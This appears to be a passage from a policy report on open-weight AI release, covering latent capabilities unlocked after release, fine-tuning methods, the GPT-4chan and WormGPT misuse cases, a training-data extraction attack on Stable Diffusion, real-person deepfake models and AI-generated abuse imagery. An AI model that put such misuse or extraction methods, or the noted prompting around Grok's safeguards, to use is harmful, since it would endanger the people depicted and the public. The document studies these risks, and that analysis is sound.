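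### Objection: publishing a paper is irreversible too

A developer seems inconsistent if it withholds weights because they cannot be recalled but publishes every detail of how it trained them, since nobody can recall a published method either.

The reply is that few readers of a paper can rebuild the model, and society has some time to prepare while they do. A developer can therefore reasonably publish the paper and withhold the weights, but it should apply the same test to both. If a paper describes a simple, inexpensive way to produce a dangerous ability, publishing it may be almost as serious as releasing the weights.

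### Objection: withholding a model has lasting costs

Delay can also do permanent damage. Researchers may abandon a project because they cannot get a model, and defenders may suffer an attack that the model would have helped them stop. A company may also build a lasting hold on the market while it has no open competitor. The OECD notes that the losses from a policy can be as irreversible as the gains. Commey likewise allows for permanent losses from centralised control, such as political capture or the failure of a service that many people depend on. As he raised these losses from the lowest to the highest quarter of their range, the share of cases in which permanent control did best fell from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent.

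Defenders of withholding can answer that a developer that waits can still release the model later, while one that has released it cannot take it back. This is true, but the time lost by waiting cannot be recovered, and the decision should take that into account. The case for waiting is also stronger if somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that a developer that finds a dangerous ability could give the operators of critical infrastructure early access, and that society could improve the screening of DNA orders. It compared this to keeping a software flaw secret until others have had time to repair it.

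A head start of this kind may achieve little if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers need three months to find a substitute. Defenders who get the model a year before the public have only about an 11 per cent chance of finishing first. A longer period of early access hardly helps, because the attackers start looking for a substitute before the public release.

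### Objection: the argument would forbid every release

Every model may have undiscovered abilities. If that alone were enough reason to withhold weights, developers could never release any, whatever their tests showed.

An irreversible release can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's expected benefit, but that the action is still worth taking if the reduced benefit exceeds the cost. Seger and colleagues thought that models too risky to release at first might become safe to release later, as society became more resilient and safeguards improved. OpenAI argued that small, cheap models were so unlikely to cause a catastrophe that their developers should not have to test for one. EleutherAI, which generally favored release, made an exception for models of unprecedented size.

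*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns this into a procedure by placing models in zones according to their risk. In the green zone, a developer may release the weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that others might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model moves into the red zone after release, the developer cannot reverse its decision, so only measures in the wider world remain.

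Developers can partly estimate what others might get a model to do by trying it themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before releasing it, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Testing altered versions is much closer to what the argument requires than testing the unaltered model. But a test can use only the methods available at the time, so the developer has to leave a margin for better ones, and there is no agreed way to set its size. The objection is justified if critics demand certainty that nothing harmful will ever turn up.

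### Objection: closed weights can be stolen

A developer that withholds its weights may still have them stolen. Bengio and colleagues write that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitment to protect their weights. Thieves would also not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful. If theft is likely, withholding weights gives up the benefits of openness and protects only against people who lack the skill to steal them.

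As of December 2025, however, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights. This is limited reassurance, because a theft could have gone unnoticed. The leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA differed from such a theft because both developers had already sent the weights to outside researchers.

Theft may also spread a model less widely than release does, because a government that steals the weights may keep them to itself. The possibility of theft makes withholding a model less useful, especially against states, but it is also a reason to protect the weights better. A developer that relies on being able to end access has to keep its servers secure for as long as the model could do harm.

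## What later work drew out of the released language models

The irreversibility argument assumes that people will get more out of a model's weights after release than its developer's tests showed. This happened within months with the 2022 language models. Researchers improved some results with better prompts and others by fine-tuning, which may add abilities the model lacked. New software also let people run the largest models on much cheaper hardware, which gave more people access to the models' existing abilities without adding new ones.

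### Step-by-step prompting

In May 2022, the month Meta released OPT, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that one sentence could greatly improve a large model's arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with a chain of reasoning. They then gave it the question and the reasoning again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number it produced as the answer. The method needs no training or worked examples.

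The main test model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps to solve, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on a harder set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy depended on the exact wording of the prompt. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 per cent on MultiArith, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 per cent. The method did not help with common-sense questions, and accuracy fell slightly on one such test.

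The original GPT-3, without the extra fine-tuning, improved from 3.3 to 19.0 per cent on MultiArith. With eight worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, it reached 44.3 per cent. This is a clear case of a latent capability, because OpenAI's customers had been using GPT-3 since 2020. Other researchers had suggested a similar phrase in 2021 but had not measured its effect across tasks.

PaLM's launch result also depended heavily on the prompt. Google got the 58 per cent it announced for the school mathematics problems by giving the model worked examples that included the reasoning. With examples that gave only the answers, PaLM solved 17.9 per cent. If Google had tested the model a few months earlier, before its researchers developed the method of including reasoning in the examples, it would probably have reported the lower figure.

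Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not improve the scores of the open models that Kojima and colleagues tested. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, EleutherAI's GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021, went from 2.7 to 2.5 per cent, and the 13-billion-parameter OPT went from 3.7 to 2.2. Their small size was probably the main reason. In the PaLM family, the sentence barely raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics (2.1 to 2.4 per cent) but more than tripled the 540-billion-parameter model's score (12.5 to 43.0).

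Kojima and colleagues did not test OPT-175B or BLOOM. Meta built OPT-175B to match the original GPT-3, so its gain would more likely be similar to GPT-3's than to text-davinci-002's. The small models lacked this ability, which gives some support to Meta's use of size as a rough guide for release. The results also show that a developer cannot assume that what happens when a new prompt is tested on a small model will hold for a large one.

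Asking a model the same question many times can also reveal more than asking once. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, tested BLOOM on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic checks. A single attempt succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the model solved 55.5 per cent of the problems at least once. The higher figure is the relevant one for a user who can easily check answers and discard the failures.

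### OPT-IML: training OPT to follow instructions

Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B often responded to an instruction by writing a dialogue that began with the instruction, instead of carrying it out. They suggested that training on instructions might solve the problem.

In December 2022, another team at Meta fine-tuned OPT on more than 1,500 language tasks, each with written instructions (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *OPT-IML*). The training used about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of OPT's original training budget, and took three days on 128 A100 processors for the 175-billion-parameter model. The team kept some whole categories of task out of the training data to test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general.

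On 14 standard tasks from the original OPT paper, fine-tuning raised the average score from 61.4 to 68.2 when the prompt contained no examples, but only from 69.9 to 70.3 when it contained 32. Fine-tuning therefore mainly made the model easier to use on these tasks, since a user could already get similar scores by adding examples to the prompt.

Results on StoryCloze, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short story, support this reading. With prompts that researchers had refined for GPT-3, the original OPT-175B scored 82.9 without examples. With a varied collection of prompts, some of them poor, it averaged only 57.0. Fine-tuning raised that average to 95.0 but left the score with the GPT-3 prompts almost unchanged at 83.3. The original model could clearly do the task fairly well, but many ordinary prompts did not draw out this ability.

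The gains were larger on tests that used several wordings for each task. On 15 tasks from one such set, fine-tuning raised OPT-175B's average score from 40.6 to 65.7 when the prompts included no examples. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 on the same tasks, about 20 points more than the original OPT-175B.

This last result is awkward for Meta's release policy, because anyone could download the 30-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it took 64 processors 19 hours, or about 1,200 processor-hours, which would cost about $2,400 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. A member of the public with the training data and the skill could thus have produced a model that did better than the one Meta was restricting when given instructions without examples.

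Fine-tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. OPT-175B's score with five examples fell from 79.9 to 59.0 on a test of tracking what a customer wants during a conversation. Adding ordinary dialogues to the training data also lowered some scores, because the model stopped using the required answer format. Iyer and colleagues warned that OPT-IML could still make false statements and produce toxic language, as Meta had found in its original tests of OPT-175B.

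### BLOOMZ

In November 2022, four months after BLOOM's release, Sutawika and colleagues at BigScience gave it similar training, fine-tuning it on tasks in 46 languages to make BLOOMZ. Without examples in the prompt, the original BLOOM had performed close to chance on their tests of language understanding. BLOOMZ scored about 53 per cent on a test of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing gives about 33 per cent. It scored 73 and 82 per cent on two tests of choosing the right continuation of a text, where guessing gives 50.

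Some of the improvement was in languages that BigScience had not meant to include. The researchers examined a sample of BLOOM's training text and found traces of other languages, often mixed into English documents or computer code. Thai made up about 0.006 per cent of the sample, which would be about 20 million tokens in the full text. After fine-tuning, the model did better at the sentence-comparison test in Thai and the other unintended languages. When BLOOM's developers published a list of its languages, they did not know that the model could also learn to handle these.

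BLOOMZ's success rate for a single attempt at HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was 12.1 per cent, down from BLOOM's 15.5. Most of BLOOMZ's fine-tuning tasks had short answers, and it wrote much shorter programs than BLOOM. In a related experiment on translation, preventing a fine-tuned model from ending its answer too early raised its score by 9 BLEU points. A lower score after fine-tuning can therefore reflect a learned tendency to answer briefly rather than a lost ability.

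### Similar discoveries in Google's private models

Google made similar improvements to PaLM without releasing its weights. In June 2022 it introduced Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. The largest Minerva model solved 33.6 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 8.8 per cent for PaLM. It solved 50.3 per cent when the researchers had it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer.

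Flan-PaLM, which Google announced in October 2022, had the same kind of instruction training as OPT-IML. In December, Google used it to develop Med-PaLM for medical questions, leaving Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged and training a short addition to the prompt on a few dozen examples. A panel of clinicians judged that 61.9 per cent of Flan-PaLM's longer answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.6 per cent of Med-PaLM's and 92.9 per cent of those written by doctors.

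The table compares the effects of instruction training on three models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | MMLU, no examples | 27.3 | 49.1 | Iyer and colleagues |
| OPT-175B | MMLU, five examples | 34.2 | 47.1 | Iyer and colleagues |
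| OPT-175B | BIG-Bench Hard, three examples | 30.2 | 35.7 | Iyer and colleagues |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | MMLU, five examples | 71.3 | 73.5 | Iyer and colleagues |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | BIG-Bench Hard, three examples | 49.1 | 57.9 | Iyer and colleagues |
| BLOOM | HumanEval, one attempt | 15.5 | 12.1 | Sutawika and colleagues |

For the OPT rows, Iyer and colleagues used a version trained on all 1,991 tasks in their collection, so some of its gain may come from practice on similar questions. Even so, OPT-175B would have scored barely better than guessing on this exam without examples in May 2022, and seven months later a version of the same model got almost half the answers right.

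Large models can evidently have latent capabilities whether or not their developers release them, but Google could decide what to do with Minerva before anyone outside the company had it.

The developers' own research teams produced OPT-IML, BLOOMZ and the PaLM variants, which weakens the claim that only outsiders with the weights will find out what a model can do. Meta and BigScience could have made many of these discoveries before release if they had waited and kept testing. The methods were not entirely new, since OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions.

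### Were the abilities already in the weights?

When a better prompt improves a result, the ability must already have been in the weights, because prompting doesn't change them. Improvements from fine-tuning are harder to interpret, since the new training data could have supplied the ability.

Several results suggest that instruction training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. OPT-IML improved on kinds of task it had not been trained on, and OPT-175B did almost as well as OPT-IML on the 14 standard tasks when the prompt contained examples. In one experiment, Sutawika and colleagues trained BLOOM only on English tasks, and its score for completing sentences in other languages rose by more than half, although the English data could not have taught it those languages.

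Other gains look more like new skills added by further training. Iyer and colleagues included Spider, a task in which the model writes a database query, in OPT-IML's training. OPT-175B's score on Spider without examples rose from 34.0 to 85.3, while the original model had reached only 50.5 even with five examples. Minerva similarly learned from a large amount of new mathematical text. But a model that had not already learned a great deal about language and code could not have picked up these skills from so little extra training, so the gains were not purely additions.

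A developer can look for the first kind of ability by trying many prompts, but has to fine-tune the model to find the second.

For the decision to release weights, it matters much less whether an ability was already hidden in them or was added in three days of fine-tuning than how much easier the weights make it to get that ability. If the original training takes 100 units of computing and fine-tuning takes 0.6, someone with the weights needs 0.6 units, while someone starting from nothing needs 100.6, about 168 times as much. A developer can fairly say that it did not put a harmful ability into its model, but it still has to consider that others can do so with so little computing.

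### Measuring the gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points on an exam may mean much more or less than ten more points in translation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a developer trained a model with an amount of computing C, and that an unimproved model would need an amount C′ to do as well as the improved one. Then

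compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement was worth as much, on that test, as training the model with five times the computing.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, which Meta's researchers made in 2023 from EleutherAI's GPT-J, an open-weight model that was then almost two years old. They fine-tuned GPT-J to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar. Toolformer beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing as training GPT-J, so on these tests the fine-tuning helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much computing as GPT-J's original training.

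Most of the techniques in their survey had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, although Minerva's cost about 10 per cent. Some methods also made each answer much more expensive. In one, a second model chose the best of 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, which raised the cost of an answer about 200-fold. That would be too expensive for a popular product, but it may not deter someone who needs only one good answer.

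These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments, so many of their estimates are only lower limits, and they had little confidence in any single one. The gains also apply to particular tasks. Toolformer did not become better than GPT-3 in general, and much of its improvement in arithmetic came from the calculator. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. They also did not know how far several improvements would add up in one model.

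The survey proposed a "safety buffer", under which developers would take precautions before a model reached a level of ability known to be dangerous. It does not establish how large the buffer should be. A gain of 5 or 20 on a mathematics test may correspond to a much smaller or larger gain in other tasks, such as writing malicious software.

### Running the largest models on cheaper hardware

Meta's own software ran OPT-175B on 16 V100 processors. Less than a year later, *FlexGen* (2023) introduced software that could run it on a single Nvidia T4 graphics processor. The T4 had 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model's 350 gigabytes of weights, so FlexGen spread the model across the graphics processor, the test computer's 208 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 1.5-terabyte disk.

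FlexGen was slow, though earlier software of this kind had been up to 100 times slower. It produced one token per second in total while working on 144 texts at once, so each text grew by one token about every two and a half minutes. That is too slow for conversation, but speed matters less for bulk work, such as sorting documents or writing large numbers of short messages. At one token per second, the machine could write about 860 messages of 100 tokens each in a day.

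A second approach was to share the work between many people's computers. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, September 2022) described a system in which participants pooled their consumer graphics cards to run BLOOM at about one step per second, fast enough for many interactive uses. They could also fine-tune the model and share the results, which most APIs did not allow. Hugging Face had suggested eight A100s for running BLOOM, but about two months after its release, Petals let people run it with much less hardware of their own.

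Both systems had limits as tools for misuse. A person using Petals depends on strangers' machines, which makes secrecy harder. FlexGen needs only one machine, but its user must have the weights. Anyone could download BLOOM's weights but not OPT-175B's, although Borzunov and colleagues wrote that everyone could download both. Lowering the cost of running OPT-175B mainly helped approved organisations that could not afford the hardware Meta recommended. It would also have helped anyone with a leaked copy.

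By then, the progress that made old weights more useful had also produced better and smaller models, so people who wanted a capable model had less reason to run one as large as OPT-175B. According to Iyer and colleagues, Google's open-weight Flan-T5 scored 54.9 on MMLU with five examples, while the improved OPT-175B, about 16 times as large, scored 47.1.

### Misuse of GPT-J

Two well-known cases of misuse involved GPT-J, the EleutherAI model behind Toolformer. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racist and extremist content. He called the result GPT-4chan and let automated accounts use it to post tens of thousands of messages on the same board without telling readers that a machine had written them.

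Kilcher had also put the weights on Hugging Face. Many AI researchers condemned the project, and Hugging Face blocked further downloads, but copies of the model remained available elsewhere. The case shows how easily one person with modest resources can turn a general language model into a source of abuse. The additional harm is harder to judge, because the board was already full of abusive posts and Kilcher presented the project as a prank and an experiment. But someone could have used the same model to harass people on a more ordinary website.

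The second case is less certain. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, on a hacking forum. The seller claimed to have built it from GPT-J and trained it on data about malicious software, but had an obvious reason to exaggerate. SlashNext asked WormGPT to write an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice and found the result persuasive. That test does not show that criminals used WormGPT successfully. The project closed within weeks of the publicity.

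Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under it and traced one to Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other to xAI's Grok, which the seller was apparently reaching through an API. Criminals thus had little reason to stay with GPT-J once better models existed. xAI controlled access to Grok, but prompting had still got around its safeguards. However, xAI could close the seller's account and improve the safeguards, which EleutherAI could not do for GPT-J.

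Neither case involved OPT-175B or BLOOM. If nobody ever traces serious harm to these two models, that will be only weak evidence that releasing them was safe. Someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, and it is usually impossible to tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. Few people had both the weights and the hardware in 2022, and by the time hardware was less of an obstacle, better models were available. The absence of traced harm would be stronger evidence that the models had not caused a large, conspicuous disaster, because investigators would have tried hard to explain one. It would give much less reassurance about releasing a stronger model that many people could run at home.

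## What users added to Stable Diffusion, and the attempts to withdraw it

Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer from its first day, and its users changed it faster than anyone changed OPT-175B or BLOOM. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) lists what appeared within a week of the release: a free program for using the model through a web browser on one's own machine, instructions for Apple laptops and a demonstration of a Photoshop plug-in. Willison was most impressed by image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a rough drawing and a caption and gets a detailed picture with the same layout. He had never got the composition he wanted from DALL-E with text alone.

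These tools made the existing model easier to use. Over the next six months, developers also found ways to teach it new subjects and to control its images much more precisely.

### Textual inversion and DreamBooth

A diffusion model learns by estimating noise. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture x′, the amount of noise t and the encoded caption c. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error

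L = ‖ε − f_θ(x′, t, c)‖²

where f_θ is the model's estimate. The methods that users added to Stable Diffusion all reduce this error on new pictures, but they differ in what they change.

Textual inversion, which researchers at Tel Aviv University and Nvidia published in early August 2022, leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only bring out what the model can already draw. The user chooses a made-up word and supplies three to five pictures of a subject, such as a particular toy. The program then searches for the numbers to represent that word in c that make L as small as possible on those pictures. Afterward, the user can put the word into ordinary prompts to get pictures of the toy on a beach or in a painting.

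DreamBooth, which Google researchers published later that month, also needs only a few pictures, but it changes the model's weights. Training on pictures of a user's dog could make every dog the model generates look like that one, so the training also includes pictures of other dogs that the original model generated.

Google's team developed DreamBooth on Imagen, a model that outsiders could not use. Programmers outside the company adapted the published method to Stable Diffusion within weeks. The public could use the method because Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion's weights.

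### LoRA and ControlNet

Fine-tuning with DreamBooth produces a new copy of the model, several gigabytes in size, for each subject. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this. Microsoft researchers introduced it for language models in 2021, and by December 2022 a programmer had adapted it to Stable Diffusion. It keeps each original table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

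W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 4 columns and A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain 8,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. People can share B and A as a small file, and anyone who has the original model can add them to it.

ControlNet, which Stanford researchers published in February 2023, lets users specify details of layout that are hard to describe in words, such as the exact position of a figure's arms. The user supplies a sketch, an outline or a stick figure in the desired pose. ControlNet copies some of the model's layers, trains the copy to follow such guides and feeds the copy's output into the original model's calculations. The original weights stay fixed, so the model keeps its general image-making ability.

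All four methods need the weights during training, because the program has to work backwards through the model's layers to find which change would reduce the error. An API that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide the information needed for this. ControlNet also copies some of the weights. A company could offer such training as a service, but users could train only within the limits it set.

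Civitai, a website for sharing image models, opened in November 2022 and became the main place to exchange these additions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a study that found more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion there.

### Training pictures recovered from the model

In January 2023, five months after the release, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly. Later papers usually cite it under the name of Nicholas Carlini, another of its authors.

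The researchers looked for copies where they were most likely to find them. They searched the model's 160 million training pictures for near-duplicates, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. The model starts each picture from different random noise, so the results for one caption normally differ. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a picture. They then compared the suspects with the training data, using the distance

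ℓ(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

where a and b are the two pictures and d is the number of values in each. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the researchers counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy.

By this test they recovered 94 training pictures. When they inspected the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye, the total rose to 109. That is about one picture for every 3,200 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the recovered pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. An ordinary user is therefore very unlikely to get a copy by accident. But 58 per cent of the recovered pictures were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and 35 per cent carried a copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

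This attack needed only known captions and a way to request many pictures, not access to the weights. The researchers, some of whom worked at Google, also carried it out on Imagen. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 pictures they tried, but these were the most duplicated in its training data, so the rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's. In a fairer comparison using unusual pictures, Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which had appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Withholding Imagen's weights made its memorisation harder for outsiders to find but did not reduce it.

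The release of the weights matters more when a developer tries to fix memorisation. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists removing duplicates from the training data as a defence and reports that it reduces memorisation, but a developer has to train a new model to benefit from it. A developer can also detect risky prompts while a model is running, but *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that such measures do not hinder an attacker who has the full weights. Even if Stability AI left a photograph out of its next model, it could not remove it from copies of the old one.

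The direct harm from the 109 pictures was probably small, because they were already public. The same flaw would be much more serious in a released model trained on private pictures, such as medical scans.

### Downloadable models of real people

A model can depict someone without memorising a photograph of them. Nasr and colleagues noted that Stable Diffusion could generate a recognisable picture of Barack Obama that matched no training picture. Fine-tuning let users generate pictures of people who were not famous, and some used it to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

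Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models shared on Civitai for depicting real people, without generating any pictures themselves. They collected every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that it depicted a particular person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four-fifths were LoRA files. The label was sometimes misleading, as one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

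That total covers models based on any image generator. To find out which generators people were using, the researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, based on their names and descriptions. Flux is an open-weight model released in August 2024 by Black Forest Labs, which Robin Rombach founded with other former Stability AI researchers.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
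|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants for depicting a real person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Variants whose name indicated sexual content | 411 (3.7%) | 208 (4.8%) |
| Downloads of real-person variants from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Hawkins and colleagues traced 810 of the problematic variants, downloaded roughly 760,000 times, to Stable Diffusion. About 90 per cent of Stable Diffusion variants had neither label, so most people who shared additions to the model were openly offering them for other purposes. Among the variants for depicting real people, 96 per cent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

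It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual pictures. Makers had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 77 of them "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to hide that purpose. Download figures are also a poor guide to the number of pictures, since someone who downloads a model may make thousands or none. The study could not count models that people exchanged privately.

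### Counts of AI-generated abuse images

Other users made sexual images of children. In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child safety organisation Thorn, linked this child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to advances by developers of open-source image models. Stable Diffusion was then the leading open image model, so it was probably used to make a large share of these images, but the available counts do not separate them by model.

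The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, published an early count in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (October 2023). It found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated pictures in a month. The charity set aside those that showed no children or were clearly legal, and twelve analysts assessed the remaining 11,108. They judged 2,562 to be criminal under the British law on realistic images and 416 under the law on drawings and other non-photographic images.

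The charity's later figures cover everything it found in a year, so they cannot be compared directly with the count from one forum. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, an increase of 14 per cent. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion made only still images, so the growth in video came from later software, some of which may build on those versions.

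The rate of growth also depends on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing such material, of which the IWF received 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025. One report can include many images. All these figures partly reflect how hard the charity looked, and AI-generated images remain a small share of the abuse material it handles, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) acknowledges.

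A helpline for British children who fear that a sexual image of them is circulating received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The reports include images that people altered without AI.

David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he knew of at least five recent cases in which someone had made sexual images of schoolchildren with what appeared to be models derived from Stable Diffusion. His wording was cautious because a finished picture rarely proves which model produced it.

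### Abuse images in the training data

Thiel had also just reported a problem with LAION-5B, the list of more than five billion links from which Stable Diffusion's training pictures came. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023, he investigated whether the list included abuse images.

The researchers checked the images without viewing them, by submitting links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches where possible. The team also used classifiers and lists of known files. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team went through more than 32 million entries. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering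 AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

The researchers had selected the most likely entries, about half of one per cent of the list, so their count can't be scaled up to the whole list. The count is still probably too low, because about 30 per cent of the links they checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

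It is less clear how much these images affected Stable Diffusion. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so it may be able to produce illegal images without any in its training data. Thiel accepted this in the report and concluded only that the abuse images probably had some influence. Thiel was particularly concerned about images that appeared repeatedly, because they could reinforce a model's depiction of specific victims. A Stability AI spokesperson said the company had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel told Hendrix that the early versions were still trained on a broad selection that included sexual material.

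Outsiders could find the problem only because the list was public, as with the earlier audit of LAION-400M. Thiel suspected that closed models had similar faults in their training data, which nobody outside the companies could check. But he thought such faults were easier to patch in a hosted model than after "just handing out a raw model to the world".

### Version 2.0 and the users who stayed behind

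Stability AI had already tried to fix the model by replacing it. On 24 November 2022, three months after the first release, it published Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data without pornography. Asked why, the company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, referred to images that could "cause legal troubles for all involved and destroy all this", according to the IWF.

The change made the unaltered model much less able to produce sexual images, but users could still fine-tune it on their own pictures, so misuse remained possible. Many users disliked the new version, which was worse at drawing people and no longer imitated some artists' styles. The loss of those styles was largely due to a new component for processing prompts. In December, Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1 because it had removed too many harmless pictures of people.

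Users did not have to switch to version 2.0. Version 1.5, released in October, remained available and was not subject to the new filter. Users had also begun to collect additions to the older versions, and many of these did not work with 2.0 because its internal structure was different. As the additions accumulated, users had more reason to keep the model that Stability AI was trying to replace.

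### Removing version 1.5 from its page

Stability AI made the first attempt to withdraw version 1.5 as soon as it was out, asking Hugging Face to take down the model, which Runway had published there. Runway objected, pointing out that it had helped create the model, and Stability AI soon dropped the request.

In December 2023, Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5, where feasible, unless somebody had added safety measures. He estimated that there were thousands of such models. More than a week after his report came out, he knew of no site that had acted.

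Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for version 1.5 in late August 2024. It did not publicly explain why, so it is unclear whether the deletion was a response to Thiel. Many programs that downloaded the model automatically from that page stopped working until someone changed the download address, and links to the page in old guides would have been dead.

Removing the official page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face briefly inconvenienced casual users and barely affected others who wanted the model, because another account on the site soon offered a copy. Hawkins and colleagues, whose data run to December 2024, found that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month there. That count includes automatic downloads, so the number of people was lower, but version 1.5 was still one of the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on the site.

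Websites can make additions harder to distribute by enforcing rules against them. Hawkins and colleagues found 799 Stable Diffusion variants for depicting real people on Civitai but only 11 on Hugging Face, which prohibited publishing people's likenesses without their consent. Civitai's rules were looser, though the difference may also reflect the sites' different users. Civitai had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. In May 2025, under pressure from a payment company, it banned models of real people, and users moved some of them to other sites.

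Such bans make harmful additions harder to find, which matters because many people who misuse a model could not make an addition themselves. A skilled user can still make one in private.

### Withdrawing LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline when Thiel's report came out. It told Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and wanted to make sure the data were safe before republishing them. The withdrawal stopped new users from getting the datasets from LAION but did not affect models that developers had already trained, where Thiel thought most of the harm lay.

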